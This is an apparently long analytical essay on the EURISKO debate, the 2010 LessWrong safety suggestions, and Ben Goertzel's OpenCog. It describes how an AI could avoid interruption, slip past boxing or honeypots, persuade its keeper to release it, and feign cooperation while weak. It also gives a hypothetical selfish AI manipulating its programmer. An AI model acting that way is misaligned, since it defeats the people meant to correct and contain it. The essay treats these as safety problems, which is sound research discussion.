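Nobody knows what *d* was for Armstrong's friend. The year before, however, a well-meaning builder was plainly and publicly warned on LessWrong before he had written any code.

The builder was cousin_it, who proposed in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* that the site's programmers write an open-source version of Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program. EURISKO had reportedly designed good integrated circuits and won a championship in a wargame called Traveller. But Lenat had never released the source code, and as far as cousin_it knew, nobody had reproduced the results. He wondered whether EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner, and he thought rebuilding the program would settle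 the matter.

That is a good scientific motive, but Yudkowsky said he was glad the source code was unpublished and that rebuilding the program would not benefit humanity. He explained that a Friendly AI has to modify itself precisely, which requires a precise theory of intelligence, whereas EURISKO modified itself by throwing together whatever worked. He called EURISKO a first step in the wrong direction, though he did not claim it had gone far enough to be dangerous. Programmers could keep making such a program slightly more impressive until it became a disaster, and he didn't know how many steps that would take.

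Others doubted that trial and error would work. One commenter compared it to designing an aircraft by adding wings and feathers and hoping it would fly. Another pointed out that trial and error had produced aeroplanes before theory did.

The warning does not seem to have worked. One reader said it made him want to take part even more, so for him *d* was negative. Despite the warning, cousin_it carried on, and when another member put Lenat's papers online he tried to read them, but the program was badly documented and this stopped him. After half an hour he reported that the worrying could stop for the moment, because he couldn't make out even the main loop, the central cycle that the program repeats. Rebuilding EURISKO would be a large creative project in its own right.

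Several people noticed at the time that obscurity is an unreliable protection. One argued that it keeps well-intentioned people as ignorant as everyone else and makes it more likely that a rogue will outsmart them. Another had found the thesis of Ken Haase, who claimed to have improved on EURISKO, and asked whether it would be irresponsible to post the link, adding that the thesis was not hard to find.

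Yudkowsky had once wanted EURISKO's source code himself. In a mailing-list message, *Re: EURISKO article obtained* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he thanked people for their offers and said he should be able to get at least a paper copy of the source if he still needed it after reading Lenat's articles. That December, he wrote that he had emailed Lenat and received no response. By his own later account, he had not yet grasped how dangerous his plans were. If Lenat had been more helpful, Yudkowsky might have revived EURISKO, which he later warned others against.

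The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the clue was in Lenat's thesis about AM, the earlier program that EURISKO grew out of. Lenat had told readers where to find AM on the university's computer and listed the files to take "if you want to steal AM". White_Flame searched for the file names and found an archive of Lenat's Stanford work, including EURISKO, which had been behind a password until Lenat died. Another user then got EURISKO running with almost no changes.

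By then EURISKO interested historians more than anyone hoping to build AGI. Withholding the code had kept amateurs from running the program for about forty years, far more than Yudkowsky's warning achieved. But withholding the code may not have prevented any harm, since EURISKO was probably never dangerous.

A commenter in the thread told Yudkowsky that if he wrote up what he had learned about the safer route, bright young people might work on those puzzles instead of EURISKO. This might have dissuaded more people, since a builder who wants an interesting problem is easier to divert than to stop. Yudkowsky said he had written up some of it but still needed to collect the posts in one place.

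### What the warning itself might cost

A commenter named rwallace thought that warnings were dangerous too. He argued that humanity cannot survive indefinitely on one planet with dwindling resources, and that survival will require software able to handle far more complexity than people can. He imagined a young researcher who would have rebuilt EURISKO and learned something crucial from it, but who hears that the program might blow up the world and instead reconsiders a job offer from the games company Electronic Arts.

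One reply broke this argument into six steps, all of which had to hold, and gave each a rough probability. Their product was about 1 in 50,000. That put the danger from warnings below 1 in 10,000, the level at which someone had earlier suggested people should at least ask whether anybody is looking into a risk.

The method is too lenient a test of the warnings. An amateur's version of EURISKO destroying the world also depends on many steps, and anyone who wrote them out and guessed a probability for each could make that look negligible too. The smallest of the six numbers was 1 percent, for the step in which worries about Friendliness drive away the person whose work was needed. The warning therefore seemed harmless largely because it was unlikely to stop anyone important, but if it stops nobody important, it doesn't prevent any disasters either.

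Still, rwallace's objection is weak for Armstrong's friend, because someone with almost no chance of building AGI probably also has almost no chance of making the breakthrough that saves civilisation. Dissuading talented researchers would be a serious loss, but they are also the people most worth dissuading if the danger is real.

### Does help encourage other builders?

Armstrong's warning pack was meant to make AI builders safer, but it would also have reached strangers who might not yet have decided to build anything. If it made building AI look respectable or manageable, it could persuade some of them to start. Suppose the pack lowers each builder's chance of disaster by 10 percent. It would still do more harm than good if it raised the number of builders by more than about 11 percent, because 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1.

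Critics of needle exchange feared the same thing in 1986, but the evaluations Single reported showed no rise in drug use in the general population. Giving practical help to people who are already doing something dangerous does not necessarily lead others to start.

That is a reason not to assume that Armstrong's pack would have encouraged many new builders. It doesn't settle the matter, because a guide to building AI more safely could attract someone who is merely curious and might teach him something about building AI, whereas a clean needle is of no use to someone who doesn't inject and doesn't make the drug stronger. Even a warning can have this effect. In the EURISKO discussion, a reader announced that he was now keener to join in. A commenter then explained that he avoided discussing dangerous approaches until someone he could influence proposed one, because there were "plenty of idiots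 to take it as an instruction manual".

A person who injects drugs also has a strong personal reason to use a clean needle, whereas nearly all the harm from an AGI would fall on people other than its builder. A builder who believes his project will fail has even less reason to spend time on precautions. The friend's excuse therefore lowers the likely value of *m* as well as *d*, although his asking for advice counts in his favour.

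One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the programmer build a device that would kill him, let the AI trigger it, and give the AI a strong incentive to do so. The commenter reasoned that if the programmer was terrified before every test run, the rest of humanity would probably be all right.

In the EURISKO discussion, a commenter called asciilifeform said he would gladly risk an unfriendly AGI rather than see the human urge to invent suppressed. Another member said this reminded him of an acquaintance who defended reckless driving by saying that life is all about taking risks. In reply, asciilifeform said that people who delay AGI should accept the blame if an asteroid that a superintelligence could have stopped wipes everyone out. He was right that delay can also harm people who never agreed to it. But such asteroids are very rare, so a few decades of delay would add little risk,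 whereas the danger from an AGI would begin as soon as somebody switched it on.

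## The safety measures proposed in 2010, and how they have held up

Several commenters on Armstrong's post answered his question as asked and suggested precautions, such as making the program less ambitious, changing its goals, or cutting it off from the outside world. Armstrong later worked on the same problems at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so his own papers are a good test of the advice he received.

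### Build something less ambitious

Vladimir Nesov recommended statistics and machine learning to anyone who only wanted a useful tool. A program that predicts house prices or plays chess has no model of anything else, so it cannot plan to do anything else. Another commenter proposed business intelligence, software that searches a company's records for profitable patterns. He thought a better tool of this kind would not make a corporation much more able to hurt people.

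Wei Dai objected that the line between narrow tools and general systems blurs. The next decade proved him right, because the general systems of the 2020s came out of machine learning. A language model is a statistical tool for predicting the next piece of text, but as researchers trained larger models, they found that these could also translate, write software and make plans. A builder who follows Nesov's advice today will be studying the methods that produce general systems. The protection came from keeping the task and the data narrow, which studying statistics doesn't guarantee.

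In the comments on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, a later post on the same forum, one reader argued for narrower AI by analogy with nuclear reactors. A reactor cannot explode like a bomb, chiefly because it lacks the parts a bomb needs, and nobody builds one by adding controls to a bomb. The reader suggested that leaving out some kinds of generality could likewise make an AI both easier to build and much safer. The post's author agreed and applied the idea to procedures too. If a project's rules offer no option to give the AI more hardware, it is harder for anyone to do so.

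The smallest project in the 2010 thread was a program that would write another program to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The first program would receive only a description of the puzzle, use a fixed amount of computing power and do nothing else. Its maker could easily check the result, because the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

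Writing a program that only solves the Tower of Hanoi is safe, and a beginner would learn something from it. But such a program cannot deceive anyone or look for more hardware, so its maker would learn little about preventing those things. Developers built today's language models without the commenter's restrictions, and those models can write the Hanoi program on request.

Another commenter described three attitudes to self-improving AI: never build it, build it only by the Singularity Institute's method, or treat it as ordinary software. The institute had not yet worked out its method, so the first two both meant that Armstrong's friend should not build it. The difficulty, as with Lenat and Eurisko, is recognising which programs count as self-improving AI.

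*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* breaks the rule into conditions that are easier to check. To improve itself explosively, a program needs the ability to change its own code, access to time, data and hardware, and enough intelligence to use them well. An amateur may misjudge the program's intelligence, but he can deny it write access to its own code and decide in advance what hardware it runs on.

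### Prove something about the code

One commenter recommended Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. The advice was to think of simple properties the builder's code should have and prove them, and to think more if he couldn't come up with any. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every possible input. The builder might prove, for example, that his program never uses more than a fixed amount of memory, or that it writes only to one folder.

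A commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* objected to this approach, arguing that "provably safe" designs typically aren't safe, especially with new technology, because a physical machine always has some feature that the theory missed. He wanted careful experiments first, then backups and ways to limit the damage, which is how people learned to manage the dangers of electricity and aeroplanes.

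Neural networks add another difficulty because their behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. A builder can prove that his code multiplies those numbers correctly and still not know what the system will do. No one knows how to write "harms nobody" as a property that Coq could check, either. Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around an AI, such as a small program that decides which files the AI may open. For a novice, the most valuable part of the advice may be to think more, because it makes him write down, before he starts, what must never happen.

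### A stop button the program does not learn to avoid

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proved a property of roughly this kind. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, they asked how people could repeatedly stop a program that learns from rewards without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and someone then shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot's learning treats these interruptions as part of the job, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to bring in the boxes. A more capable robot might learn to disable its off button.

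Whether this happens depends on how the program learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, both update the table by adding the reward just received to the value of what comes next, slightly discounted because it lies in the future. They calculate the value of what comes next differently:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, even if the program then does something else.
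- Sarsa uses the value of the action the program actually takes.

An interruption forces an action on the robot. Suppose that after the robot opens the warehouse door, its best action is worth 10, the forced action is worth 0, and the operator interrupts half the time. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns opening the door a value of 10, while Sarsa assigns it about 5. If another job is worth 8, the Sarsa robot learns to leave the door shut, while the Q-learning robot keeps opening it because the interruptions have not changed its estimate.

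Sarsa needs only a small change, which is to update using the action the program would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This agent would need too much computation to run on any real computer. They offered this result as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist being shut down.

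The proofs assume that the designer has already written a correct reward function, which a novice is likely to get wrong. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the program must also be able to get from any situation to any other, so no mistake can be permanent. And it has to keep trying every action in every situation, which it cannot do if the operator always stops it at the same point, so the button must sometimes fail. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the button could work 90 percent of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99 percent after 10,000. It would be least reliable when the program is new, which few people would want. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) likewise points out that the method blocks the unwanted learning only if the button's reliability rises slowly enough.

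MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) described the result as a new angle on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. The result offers a rare kind of safety property, one that a novice can get by choosing one standard algorithm over another, without following the proof. But builders of powerful systems mostly use other algorithms. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly, are a common way to train language models with rewards. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), these methods are not safely interruptible without modification, but a simple change sometimes fixes this.

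### Goals with diminishing returns

Peter de Blanc suggested giving the AI a goal with diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last. Suppose its utility, the score it tries to maximise, is the square root of the number of units it has. A sure 100 units gives a utility of 10. An even chance of 300 units or nothing gives an expected utility of ½ × √300, or about 8.7, so the AI takes the sure 100. An AI whose utility equalled the number of units would gamble, because the gamble yields 150 units on average. If trying to seize power is a gamble, the first AI should be less inclined to do it.

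De Blanc hoped that an AI with diminishing returns would trade with AIs in other universes, and that a friendly one among them might ask for humanity's survival. If the first AI already controlled a great deal, it would lose little by sparing a small part of it. He then realised that an AI open to such trades would also be open to threats, and said he was no longer confident in the suggestion.

The AI would still gain from every extra unit. Going from 100 to 200 units raises its utility from 10 to about 14.1. If it could get the extra units safely, it would have no reason to refuse them.

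A large enough prize also makes the gamble worthwhile. Suppose seizing power would bring the AI 1,000,000 units and failure would leave it with nothing. Success has a utility of 1,000, so the AI should give up its sure 100 units whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. Without diminishing returns, the threshold would be 0.01 percent. The square root raises the threshold a hundredfold, but that doesn't help if the AI is capable enough to expect to win.

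Giving the AI a goal it can finish is less safe than it might seem. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one paperclip exists and 0 if none does. An AI that maximises *expected* utility may not stop after making one, because it can never be completely certain that the paperclip exists. It might have misread its camera, or somebody might have thrown the paperclip away.

If a paperclip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the AI's expected utility is 0.999. A second paperclip with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure raises this to 0.999999, and a third raises it again. Better cameras and armed guards would also raise it. The gains become tiny but never reach zero, and nothing else in the goal outweighs them.

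### Penalising impact

Such an AI would stop at one paperclip if further effort cost it something. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose charging it for changing the world. Their AI maximises

*U* = *u* − *μR*

where *u* is its ordinary goal, *R* is a penalty for its impact on the world, and *μ* sets how heavily the penalty counts. The ordinary goal has an upper limit that the AI can easily get close to. In the paperclip example, the second paperclip adds less than 0.001 to *u*, so even a slight penalty for making it would be enough to stop the AI at one.

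Defining *R* is difficult because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is on with one in which a random fault kept it off. Many of the differences are trivial, such as the exact positions of atoms. They therefore suggest, as one option, describing the world by a vast number of unrelated measurements, including the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty depends on how much switching on the AI changes the probabilities of different combinations of values. No single measurement matters much, but an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of the millions or billions being used.

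Setting *μ* is also dangerous. The obvious method is to start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reduce it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. A novice could easily mistake this gradual reduction for careful testing. There may be no safe setting, because people would notice and discuss anything a powerful AI did, and that alone could change the future.

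One of their workarounds uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. An asteroid is approaching, and each AI calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each AI's objective counts only what happens if the other is switched off. In that case the laser would lack the second coordinate and miss, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other working.

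Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that calculates *R*. They observed that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. *Low impact agency* (2023) still found the concept hard to define, let alone implement. An unskilled builder can use only an informal version, by giving his program a small job whose completion he can check.

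### Seal it in

Another commenter on Armstrong's post wanted to isolate the hardware. The user would choose every input, and the machine would have no means of physical action, such as robotic arms, or of unexpected communication, such as a radio transmitter. The commenter thought that once this system was intelligent enough, people could work on making it friendly without risking the end of the world.

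The obvious weakness of a sealed AI is the person who talks to it. In the AI-box experiment, one player acts as a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. One commenter had read about the experiment, found it unconvincing and still recommended a sealed AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, note that players in the AI role succeeded surprisingly often, although the experiments were informal.

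Armstrong had been working on this weakness for years. *Thinking inside the box*, his 2012 paper with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined oracles, which are AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that controlling even an oracle was a considerable challenge. Armstrong and O'Rourke later designed two oracles under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that the AI was arbitrarily intelligent, that its highest reward came from escaping, and that at least one possible answer would get it released.

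The counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer and automatically scores it against what later happens. Otherwise, it switches the oracle off without a reward and lets people read the answer. The reward is *I* × *S*, where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* measures accuracy. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, because its reward is zero whenever people read the answer. Its best policy is to predict accurately what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

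Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Investors reacted to any prediction they saw, so a company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company was due to earn 6 and the published prediction was 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

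It is often acceptable for an oracle's prediction to turn out wrong because people acted on it. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains, somebody who asks about future dangers wants people to use the answer to prevent them. A greater limitation is that an automatic system has to be able to score the answer. For example, the oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody actually tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

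The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers. A plain "yes" or "no" is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. The danger returns if people combine answers. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits (32 possibilities) and get a 10-bit answer (1,024 possibilities) by asking two oracles for half each. The full answer might be harmful even if each half is harmless.

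A novice could apply the low-bandwidth rule by asking only multiple-choice questions. But chatbots became popular by writing long answers that people read in full, and companies train them partly on how much people like those answers. Both oracle designs also assume that the AI can't escape its box.

### Isolation in amateur hands

*How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* argues for isolating AI while it is still fairly weak. It predicts that the first AGIs will fall well short of the intelligence needed to improve themselves explosively, so ordinary computer security could contain them while people experiment on them. The proposed precautions include strict control over copies of the source code and, much like Yudkowsky's 2001 counter, a failsafe that freezes the program if too much of its code changes too fast.

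Another suggestion from the 2010 thread was to test the AI in an isolated virtual world. The appeal was that an AI raised in a world unlike ours would learn little it could use against people. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they know a great deal about our world before anyone puts them in a simulation.

A simulation can still show what an AI would try to do. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* suggests honeypots, controlled situations set up to catch an AI misbehaving. But an AI that recognised the trap could behave well until it was released.

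The post assumes a large, well-funded project whose researchers develop the safety procedures alongside the AI. Its author thought it incredibly unlikely that an AGI would come out of somebody's basement. An amateur who downloads a capable model has the AI without the funding, the researchers or their procedures. If he relies on a software setting to keep it off the internet, one mistake can connect it, and he may never notice. The 2010 commenter had proposed a cruder safeguard, a machine with no transmitter.

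An amateur can follow that advice with a spare computer that has no network hardware, no saved passwords and nothing attached that moves. But most people who run agents now want them to do things online, such as answering email, which requires giving the agent access to their email.

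## OpenCog: an AGI project that chose its own safeguards

Ben Goertzel had read and admired the warnings about AGI. He endorsed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, the text behind the institute's 2001 guidelines, as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. He signed the endorsement, which appears in the text itself, as chief technology officer of Webmind, the start-up that ran out of money before it could finish an AGI.

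Goertzel's next company, Novamente, did consulting work on narrow AI to pay for AGI research. Goertzel (2004), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, complained that the money was coming in far too slowly. In 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute provided the first funding for OpenCog, an AGI project based on Novamente's code. OpenCog was open-source, so anyone could read, copy and change its code.

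Armstrong's friend had a few links to read. Goertzel had years of argument with the people who wrote them.

### What Yudkowsky asked of him

In a mailing-list exchange about Novamente, Goertzel said he expected to learn how to make an AGI moral by experimenting with early ones, though he might later find that he needed a systematic theory. Yudkowsky answered that without such a theory Goertzel could not tell whether he needed one, because the experiments might go well until it was too late.

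Yudkowsky's example was a programmer who thinks all morality rests on rational self-interest and that AIs improve slowly. He builds a completely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperation is in its own interest. This is true while the AI is weak and depends on him, so it behaves well and his theory seems correct. Once the AI is much cleverer than he is, it no longer needs him. It can also predict what he hopes to hear, so it offers to design a better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with making proteins. His earlier tests were accurate, but they only covered an AI that still needed him.

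Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to accept that he was not yet ready to create an AI beyond human intelligence, but did not ask him to abandon Novamente. As a test, he proposed that Goertzel look for the fatal flaw in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Yudkowsky argued that if Goertzel could not find a flaw in something so simple, he would not find one in Novamente. Goertzel replied that he had no time that week and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. Yudkowsky answered that the laws of nature still apply to researchers who are tired and overworked.

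But Goertzel fairly objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that an AGI had no significant chance of turning out well by accident. Yudkowsky agreed, and said his conclusion came from a large body of theory he had not written down. He was therefore asking Goertzel, who had a company to fund, to change course because of an argument Goertzel could not check.

### The institute's research director

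In January 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". About three years later his institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research. A biography from that period, *Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for overseeing the direction of the institute's research. By his own account, OpenCog was the only research he directed there.

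Wei Dai raised the contradiction in 2010. He quoted the 2005 remark, asked how the two men had settled their dispute, and noted that nobody at the institute seemed willing to say. Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel was harmless because he was unlikely to succeed.

That may have been a sound forecast, but it was an odd reason for the institute to support him. If OpenCog had almost no chance of producing an AGI, the institute's money could do little to bring one about. If the money did improve OpenCog's chances, then by Yudkowsky's reckoning it also raised the chance that everyone would die.

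The institute may also have wanted the arrangement to satisfy its critics. One comment from its side presented OpenCog as an answer to people who would not support an organisation that wrote no code, and Goertzel's appointment as an answer to complaints that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials. Neither seems to have persuaded them. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that Goertzel's title made it harder for the institute to tell other builders to stop.

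"He won't succeed" is a prediction about one man's ability. To turn it into a safety policy, the institute would have needed to decide in advance what result would prove it wrong and how to respond. For example, it could have agreed to stop the funding if OpenCog learned several unfamiliar jobs without new programming. It would also have needed a way to stop others from developing the code, which was already public.

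The institute later withdrew for other reasons. After its leadership changed, it decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel described his latest AGI work on his blog, and commenters told him they hoped it would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100 percent sure that an AGI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

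He said he could not find the argument for it written out anywhere, so he assembled one from four claims he had often heard:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
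- Unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff would probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed throughout history and already took many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected fairly gradual progress towards that point. He had no firm view on how a takeoff would end.

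He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, for much the same reasons that limit proofs about ordinary code. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

His alternative was to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Researchers could develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results, and humanity could then decide whether to continue or pause. This is a form of restraint, but it comes later than the institute wanted. The plan works only if the early systems are weak enough to be safe and similar enough to later ones to be informative. Yudkowsky's selfish AI would be a problem for that assumption.

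One LessWrong reader objected that Goertzel had misunderstood why fragile values matter. This reader worried less that an AGI's human-like values might drift than that programmers might never manage to install them. Another offered human psychopaths as a counterexample to Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A third compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in whatever its makers did not test. This reader argued that programmers who cannot get accounting software right the first time should not expect to get "don't kill everyone" right the first time.

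Some readers thought he had a point about the missing argument. One wrote that if nobody could link to a clear, well-structured version, the institute should make writing it a priority. Another doubted that a complete proof of safety was feasible, but saw many options between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best.

Goertzel argues well against the words "highly likely", but his argument gives much less support for going ahead. Suppose, as an invented example, that a successful AGI has a 10 percent chance of a hard takeoff and that half of hard takeoffs kill everyone. The Scary Idea is then false, but AGI still has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. With 6.9 billion people alive in 2010, that is an expected 345 million deaths.

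He also argued that delay kills people, since AGI could cure diseases, and joked that those who held it up were killing his grandmother. About 55 million people a year were dying at the time. Even if AGI would have prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, it would take about six years of delay to cause 345 million deaths. Counting only people already alive, a delay of up to six years would therefore be justified if it removed the whole 5 percent risk. If the delay removed none of the risk, Goertzel would be right to object to it. Whether to delay depends on what researchers would learn while they waited, and he thought they would learn little without building anything.

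Goertzel continued the debate in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course in general. A reader was puzzled that Goertzel seemed to accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, yet did not see why his project alarmed anyone.

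In his 2010 post, Goertzel named the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the knowledgeable people who rejected the Scary Idea. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser used one of Bostrom's papers to argue against Goertzel. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay on Bostrom's book of the same name, describes Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even restricting it to a small group of government-approved researchers.

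### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt set out the safeguards that OpenCog's own developers favoured. They hoped to make a good outcome "significantly more likely than not", and proposed nine methods:

1. Design the AGI to learn ethics in several ways. It should compare new situations with remembered ones, reason from principles, form good habits and respond to other people's emotions.
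2. Teach it in stages, as one would a child, so that it learns to share before it hears about abstract justice.
3. Give it a few stable top goals, let it derive smaller goals from them, and have these goals govern much of what it does.
4. Keep its early self-improvement slow and involve people closely.
5. Connect it to the internet and to large numbers of people, so that it learns from more than its makers.
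6. Build online tools that help people with opposing views to agree on values the AGI could adopt. The model was a method used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together.
7. Create many AGIs with similar ethics, so that the others can correct one that goes wrong.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Start serious AGI development early.

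An independent builder could try the staged teaching. OpenCog's developers planned to have human players teach game characters, rewarding or scolding them and explaining why. This might catch simple mistakes, but Yudkowsky's selfish AI would do well in every lesson.

A programmer can also give a system explicit top goals, at least in a system like OpenCog, which stored goals as statements it could reason about. Yudkowsky had recommended much the same in 2001. By February 2012 OpenCog's game characters had goals such as getting energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. The developers had not chosen these goals to make the characters friendly, and were still studying how the goals interacted. Goertzel and Pitt also admitted that a system might not pursue the goals on its list, because its other processes could lead it to do something else.

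Slow self-improvement sounds like Yudkowsky's controlled ascent, but Goertzel and Pitt relied on the AGI having a strong built-in motivation to consult people before changing itself, which nobody knew how to create. Yudkowsky's counter is cruder and easier to build, since it stops a primitive program whether or not the program has that motivation.

Connecting the system to the internet is the easiest of the nine safeguards for an amateur to try, and probably the worst. Goertzel and Pitt noted that their advice to let an AGI improve itself in close contact with people was almost the opposite of boxing it. They thought an AGI in touch with many people was less likely to develop in a strange direction. But wide contact gives a badly designed system more ways to do damage, and lets strangers teach it whatever they like. A builder who cannot judge his system's goals would do better to isolate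 it.

AGIs in a community would need to understand one another's thinking well enough to notice when one of them had changed. OpenCog's design included a translator for this, called Psynese, but the developers had not built it, and OpenCog still ran mostly as a single application. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that the community would offer no protection if one member underwent a hard takeoff. It would also help little if every member had inherited the same mistake.

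The remaining design ideas depended on knowledge that nobody had. Programmers could build separate memory systems, but they had no tested theory of how to combine them into mature ethical judgement. Nobody knew how to turn a worldwide discussion into goals for a machine, either. Goertzel and Pitt suggested an "AGI Nanny" to keep ethics from falling behind software. This system would have at least human intelligence, and it would police the world, prevent anyone from creating more advanced AGI too soon, and eventually give up control. They acknowledged that building it would require dramatic advances in AGI and that it might behave unpredictably.

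The case for starting early is that computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same AGI idea takes longer to develop now than it will in ten years. Slow development gives the ethical theory time to keep up. If careful developers wait, somebody less careful could start later and build AGI in a rush. But early projects also publish ideas, train programmers and produce code that later projects can use, so they may speed up the rush they are meant to avoid. Their lessons may not carry over to other designs, either. Years of experiments with OpenCog's explicit goals would teach researchers little about a language model, which has no such list of goals to inspect.

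### Would stopping OpenCog have stopped anyone else?

Goertzel was sure that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. He and Pitt thought a ban would fail even if governments wanted one. Before any dramatic breakthrough, officials would be unable to tell a harmless narrow program from a step towards AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt also imagined hackers secretly adding characters to video games that were more intelligent than the law allowed. After a breakthrough, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would refuse to give them up, and a secret AI project is much harder to detect than a nuclear test.

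Like Yudkowsky in 2001, they feared that a ban would leave the work to less careful people. That is a reason for a careful builder to keep working, but it does not show that he should publish his code.

### Does open code make AGI safer?

Goertzel and Pitt thought open development was probably safer than secret development, though they presented this as an intuition. They distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Outsiders could seize control of a secret project, or one of its members could defect. An open project would have more people looking for mistakes.

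They recognised that terrorists could copy an open AGI project. But they pointed out that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorists made little use of it, apparently because people who join such groups seldom have the skills to turn published research into working technology.

That is somewhat reassuring about malicious people, but much less so about careless ones. Careless AGI builders are programmers, often enthusiastic ones, and open code is most useful to such people. They can also delete any safeguard that slows them down. Goertzel and Pitt themselves described a possible race in which one team tries to build an AGI Nanny while another hurries to build a self-improving AGI, both starting from the same code.

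More reviewers help when they know what a mistake looks like. They can find a crash or a security hole, but they might all miss a goal that causes trouble only when the system becomes much more intelligent. Secrecy doesn't solve that problem, and it keeps out critics who might notice such a goal. OpenCog's developers published the fact that its early goals had nothing to do with friendliness, so outsiders can know about it.

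The Singularity Institute came to prefer closed development. For an unskilled builder, the best compromise may be to publish the safety ideas and experimental results but withhold the code that would save a careless stranger years of work. Similar arguments later arose over releasing trained models, which take far less skill to use than OpenCog did.

### How the bet turned out

Goertzel was optimistic about his schedule. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and at a conference in 2009 he gave a similar talk in which he said seven years were left. He added the caveat that the original ten had assumed people really tried.

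The Singularity did not arrive in 2016. Goertzel later founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services, and OpenCog's developers began rewriting their system under the name OpenCog Hyperon. The general systems that appeared in the 2020s were language models from other laboratories. OpenCog never became powerful enough to seriously test the nine methods, so its harmlessness is not evidence that they work.

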